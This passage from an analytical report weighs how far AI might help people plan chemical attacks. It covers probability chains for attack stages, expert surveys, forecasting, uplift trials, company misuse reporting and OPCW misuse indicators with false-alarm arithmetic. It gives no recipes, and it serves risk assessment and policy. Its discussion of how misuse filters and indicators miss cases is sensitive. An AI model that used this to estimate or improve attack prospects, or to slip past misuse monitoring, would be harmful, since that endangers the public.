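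| It is faster than working without it | The same experiment took under six hours, but nobody timed a comparison | Demonstration in principle, with no comparison |
| It reduces the expertise needed | Specialists ran the experiment; a review of AI in synthetic biology | Assertion |
| Someone has tried to misuse it in this way | Anthropic's two toxin cases, in which the purpose is unproven | No established misuse attempt |

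Whether the claim about speed holds depends on where design ends. Software is clearly faster at producing a list, since no chemist could write out 40,000 plausible structures in six hours. But if design ends only when a chemical is confirmed to be harmful, making and testing false leads could use up most of the time saved.

The OPCW's advisers offer less evidence about expertise than their wording suggests. Their passage on signs of misuse refers to "peer-reviewed analyses" and says that AI may open sophisticated chemistry to people with limited technical backgrounds, but it cites only one paper, about synthetic biology. The chemical trial by Gupta and colleagues doesn't supply the missing evidence. Its participants had little training, but the organisers told them which chemical to plan around, so nobody had to design one.

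A harmless experiment could test both halves of the sentence. Researchers could ask students and professional chemists to find new molecules with a safe, measurable property, such as glowing a certain colour, and give half of each group the design software. A laboratory would then make and measure the best candidates without knowing who had proposed them. It would count against the claim about speed if people with the software did not reach a working molecule sooner, and against the claim about expertise if students did no better with the software than without it. Data on toxicity may be better or worse than data on colour, so the result would apply only partly to toxic molecules.

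On present evidence, a reasonable estimate is a 75 to 95 per cent chance that the software would save trained chemists time in such an experiment. Drug companies already use these tools, and one AI model has helped chemists find good conditions for an unfamiliar reaction in 15 runs. For the students, 35 to 75 per cent seems reasonable, since directing and checking a program can be hard even when running it is easy. Neither range estimates the probability of an attack, and both are judgements, so a chemist who uses the software every day might give different figures.

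The advisers recommend that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell or publish such software, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and make those companies aware of the treaty. These measures suit evidence of this quality because they are cheap and easy to stop. A law against publishing toxicity data would need much better evidence that the tools help untrained people, and some reason to think those people could also manage the stages after design.

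### Combining the steps

An attack requires every stage to succeed, so its overall chance is a product:

P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Each *p* after the first is the chance of completing that stage for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. The overall chance is about 3 per cent if every figure is 0.5, and about 33 per cent if every figure is 0.8. Two advisers who differ only moderately about each stage can therefore differ by a factor of ten about the overall chance. To estimate what AI adds, an adviser must do the calculation twice for the same person, once with AI and once without.

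The figure for each stage must be the chance of success among people who completed the earlier stages, because those people are more likely to be skilled. Suppose a plot has five stages. Half of all plotters are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of success at every stage, while the other half are unskilled and have a 0.1 chance. The average chance across all plotters is 0.5 at each stage, and multiplying five of these averages gives 3 per cent. But 90 per cent of those who complete the first stage are skilled, so their average chance at the second stage is 0.82, and the average approaches 0.9 at later stages. The overall chance of success is therefore about 30 per cent, almost ten times the figure from multiplying the averages.

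Gupta and colleagues applied this rule when they asked experts to score attack plans. The experts had to rate each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, even if they had given those stages very low scores. This instruction is right, but easy to follow only partly. A rater who judges a later stage from the plan's text alone, without considering what sort of person would have got that far, will still tend to make the total too low.

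A serious objection to this method is that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 0.8 each give 11 per cent, and 20 give about 1 per cent, although the event hasn't changed. The probability of each step should rise as the steps get smaller, but people hesitate to write 0.98, so every extra step lowers the overall estimate.

A simple chain also assumes one route and one attempt. If a plotter gets two independent tries at each of five stages, with an even chance each time, the overall chance of success rises from 3 to 24 per cent. Listing many routes to the same disaster can mislead in the other direction. Twenty independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give an 18 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, which looks alarming even if nobody has examined any of them closely.

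The best protection is to use a few broad stages and compare the resulting estimate with the historical record. The database that Gupta and colleagues use lists 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. Of these plots, 55 per cent led to a release, and just under 3 per cent caused 100 or more casualties. A five-stage estimate of 3 per cent is therefore close to the record for mass-casualty attacks, but it is far too low for a chemical attack of any size unless the adviser can explain why the plot in question is harder than most. The record is also biased because it omits plots that nobody discovered.

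Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, specialists in terrorism and policing put the average chance of delivering the chemical weapon at 23 per cent, about twice the chemists' estimate for the same AI-assisted plans. An adviser who reports only one of these figures hides a disagreement that could change the decision.

### Asking experts

Structured surveys are meant to get better estimates from experts than an ordinary meeting would. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a form of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after learning what others think. Each expert gives a best guess and an interval around it, which helps reduce overconfidence. The developers of this risk-modeling method consider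 a direct formula from test scores to risk unworkable, so they ask experts how the chance of success at each step would change as AI models improve.

A survey like this can show what informed people believe, and how much they disagree, before there are any data. It can't show whether they are right, but two studies of biological risk allow a partial check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 people with good forecasting records estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

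In the second study, experts made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much AI would help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong's laboratory trial before they were known. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, and 12 per cent of those without it. The real figures were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 per cent for the AI group. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 16 per cent, although the groups were small enough for chance to explain the differences between them.

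Experts had therefore underestimated how quickly AI would do well on a test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. If chemists make the same errors, AI will score higher on the next benchmark than they expect and help beginners less in the next laboratory trial. Two results from biology are weak evidence that chemists will make these errors, but they are a good reason to ask experts about test scores and practical success separately.

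The estimates in the two studies are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top virologists. AI had already matched them when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet their median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was also 0.3 per cent. The panels and exact definitions differed, but people may still be poor at predicting how a future result will change their minds.

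A median can also hide wide disagreement. The middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. After 65 of the participants learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

Some researchers use assumed capabilities to estimate yearly risks. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. Readers can easily challenge each assumption separately. Most of the numbers would be useless for chemical weapons, because the estimated damage depends on a disease that spreads.

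The main published survey for chemistry is by Bajema and Zarka. Another project, funded by the British foreign ministry, covers both chemical and biological weapons. The University of Sussex's *Calming the storm* reports that the project's researchers found many concerns about AI were either very general or limited to specific scenarios, and that interviews helped them establish what people were worried about. They are now using a Delphi study to ask how well existing treaties and institutions could handle particular scenarios. The study could show governments where they are unprepared, but not how likely the scenarios are.

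### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A forecasting question goes further than a survey because it defines in advance what will count as a yes. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked whether a state will use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in an armed conflict by the end of 2030. The answer is yes only if two recognised international bodies, or at least three reputable national intelligence agencies from different countries, confirm the use. That question doesn't involve AI, but a question about AI could be equally precise. For example, a forecaster could ask whether, by the end of 2028, a court or official inquiry will publish a finding that someone used an AI system to plan a poisoning that injured at least one person. This wording leaves out whether the poisoning would have happened without the AI, because few courts will need to decide that.

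Forecasters of rare events are hard to judge. A common measure of accuracy is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, so zero is a perfect score. If no attack occurs, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and one of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001. Both scores are almost perfect, though one forecaster thought the danger ten times greater. It is better to also ask forecasters questions that will resolve soon, such as whether a trial published by the end of 2027 will find that AI doubles novices' success at a harmless synthesis.

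*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a more elaborate arrangement, partly because most prediction markets use vague questions. One organisation would write a detailed account of a possible AI catastrophe. A second group, experienced in pricing risks as insurers do, would estimate its probability and the losses it would cause, and the organisation would publish the account with revised estimates. For chemical weapons, a detailed account might be unsafe to publish. Detail can also mislead, because many readers find a vivid story more believable even though each added detail can only make that exact story less probable.

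Nobody knows yet whether good general forecasters can answer the technical questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants thought some of these forecasters could compete with specialists on certain tasks. It remained unclear whether they could estimate the chance that an AI model's ability would give real help with one step of a cyberattack. The same doubt applies to chemistry, and few experts understand both chemical weapons and AI.

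### Trials, totals and outside access

A laboratory trial on harmless stand-in chemistry would be the most direct test of whether AI helps people do chemical work. The published laboratory trials, including the one that the non-profit Active Site ran and Hong and colleagues reported, concern biology. The main weakness of such a trial is that nobody can directly test the link between the safe task and the dangerous one. Most participants in the survey by Parry and colleagues thought that success in Active Site's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to build an influenza virus. That belief is reasonable, but it means that even a well-run trial depends on expert judgement to connect its results to the dangerous task.

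Uplift in a trial doesn't translate directly into risk. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a success rate five times higher little more than doubled the estimated risk. These figures are for biology, but an adviser should expect something similar in chemistry, where production is also only one stage of an attack.

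AI companies could supply evidence about attempts to misuse their models. They now publish mainly selected cases, although Anthropic has counted research efforts by one group of state institutions over 30 days. A useful report on chemical misuse would give the number of chemistry conversations, how many the filters flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, and how many the reviewers judged to be misuse attempts. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the conversations that passed the filters, to estimate how many attempts the filters missed.

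Without such totals, a rise in reported attempts could simply reflect more users or closer monitoring. Even complete totals would cover only one company's service and leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

Independent access to evaluations would let someone other than the developer check the results. The UK AI Security Institute already tests some models before release, and a US government agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. But outsiders still see little of the evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite a review called STREAM, which found that no company's model report met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

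Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but an outside evaluator could still publish the number of chemical questions, who took part, the comparison group, the score and the grade of the evidence without revealing anything dangerous. The main weakness of relying on an outside evaluator is that it usually needs the developer's permission, and may hesitate to publish a harsh result if that could end its access.

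### Warning signs and false alarms

The OPCW's advisers recommend a list of indicators to help national authorities recognise the misuse of AI. They suggest four possible signs:

- someone acquires or makes scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate context
- unusual patterns of queries appear on synthesis-planning platforms
- someone uses anonymous access to software for sensitive queries
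- someone rapidly develops new precursors or intermediates (substances formed on the way to a final product).

Unlike the other methods, indicators could show where to look. They might matter most when someone in one country designs an experiment and a laboratory in another carries it out. The advisers suggest workshops with member states' experts to develop the list of indicators, and they want the OPCW to keep revising it.

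As drafted, the signs are hard to use. An official can observe a purchase but has to investigate to learn whether it lacks "legitimate context". Rapid work on new intermediates is also an ordinary part of drug discovery. The advisers drew the signs from a review of AI in synthetic biology, a general survey of AI risks and draft US guidance on managing misuse, and they give no error rates. They also count honest mistakes as misuse, so a total based on the list could include careless students as well as poisoners.

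False positives are the main weakness, because real cases are so rare. Suppose that 200,000 people use synthesis-planning software and two of them are planning harm. An indicator that flags both, along with only 0.5 per cent of the harmless users, will produce about 1,000 false alarms. A flagged person then has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, which may justify a second look at the records but not a raid.

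Combining indicators can help a great deal, provided they fail for different reasons. The OPCW's advisers explain this principle in their chapter on chemical detectors. The same harmless substance is unlikely to set off sensors that measure different properties, so agreement between them is stronger evidence. Suppose a second sign, such as an unexplained purchase, flags the two dangerous users and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, independently of the first. Only about five harmless people would trigger both signs, and a person flagged twice would have a 29 per cent chance of being dangerous.

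In practice, signs are rarely that independent. A chemist who develops antidotes may ask unusual questions and buy unusual chemicals for the same legitimate reason. If one in ten of the harmless people flagged by the first sign also showed the second, about 100 of them would remain, and the chance that a person flagged twice was dangerous would fall to 2 per cent. Before authorities rely on any of these signs, the OPCW could ask several drug companies and defence laboratories to record how often their staff show them in an ordinary month.
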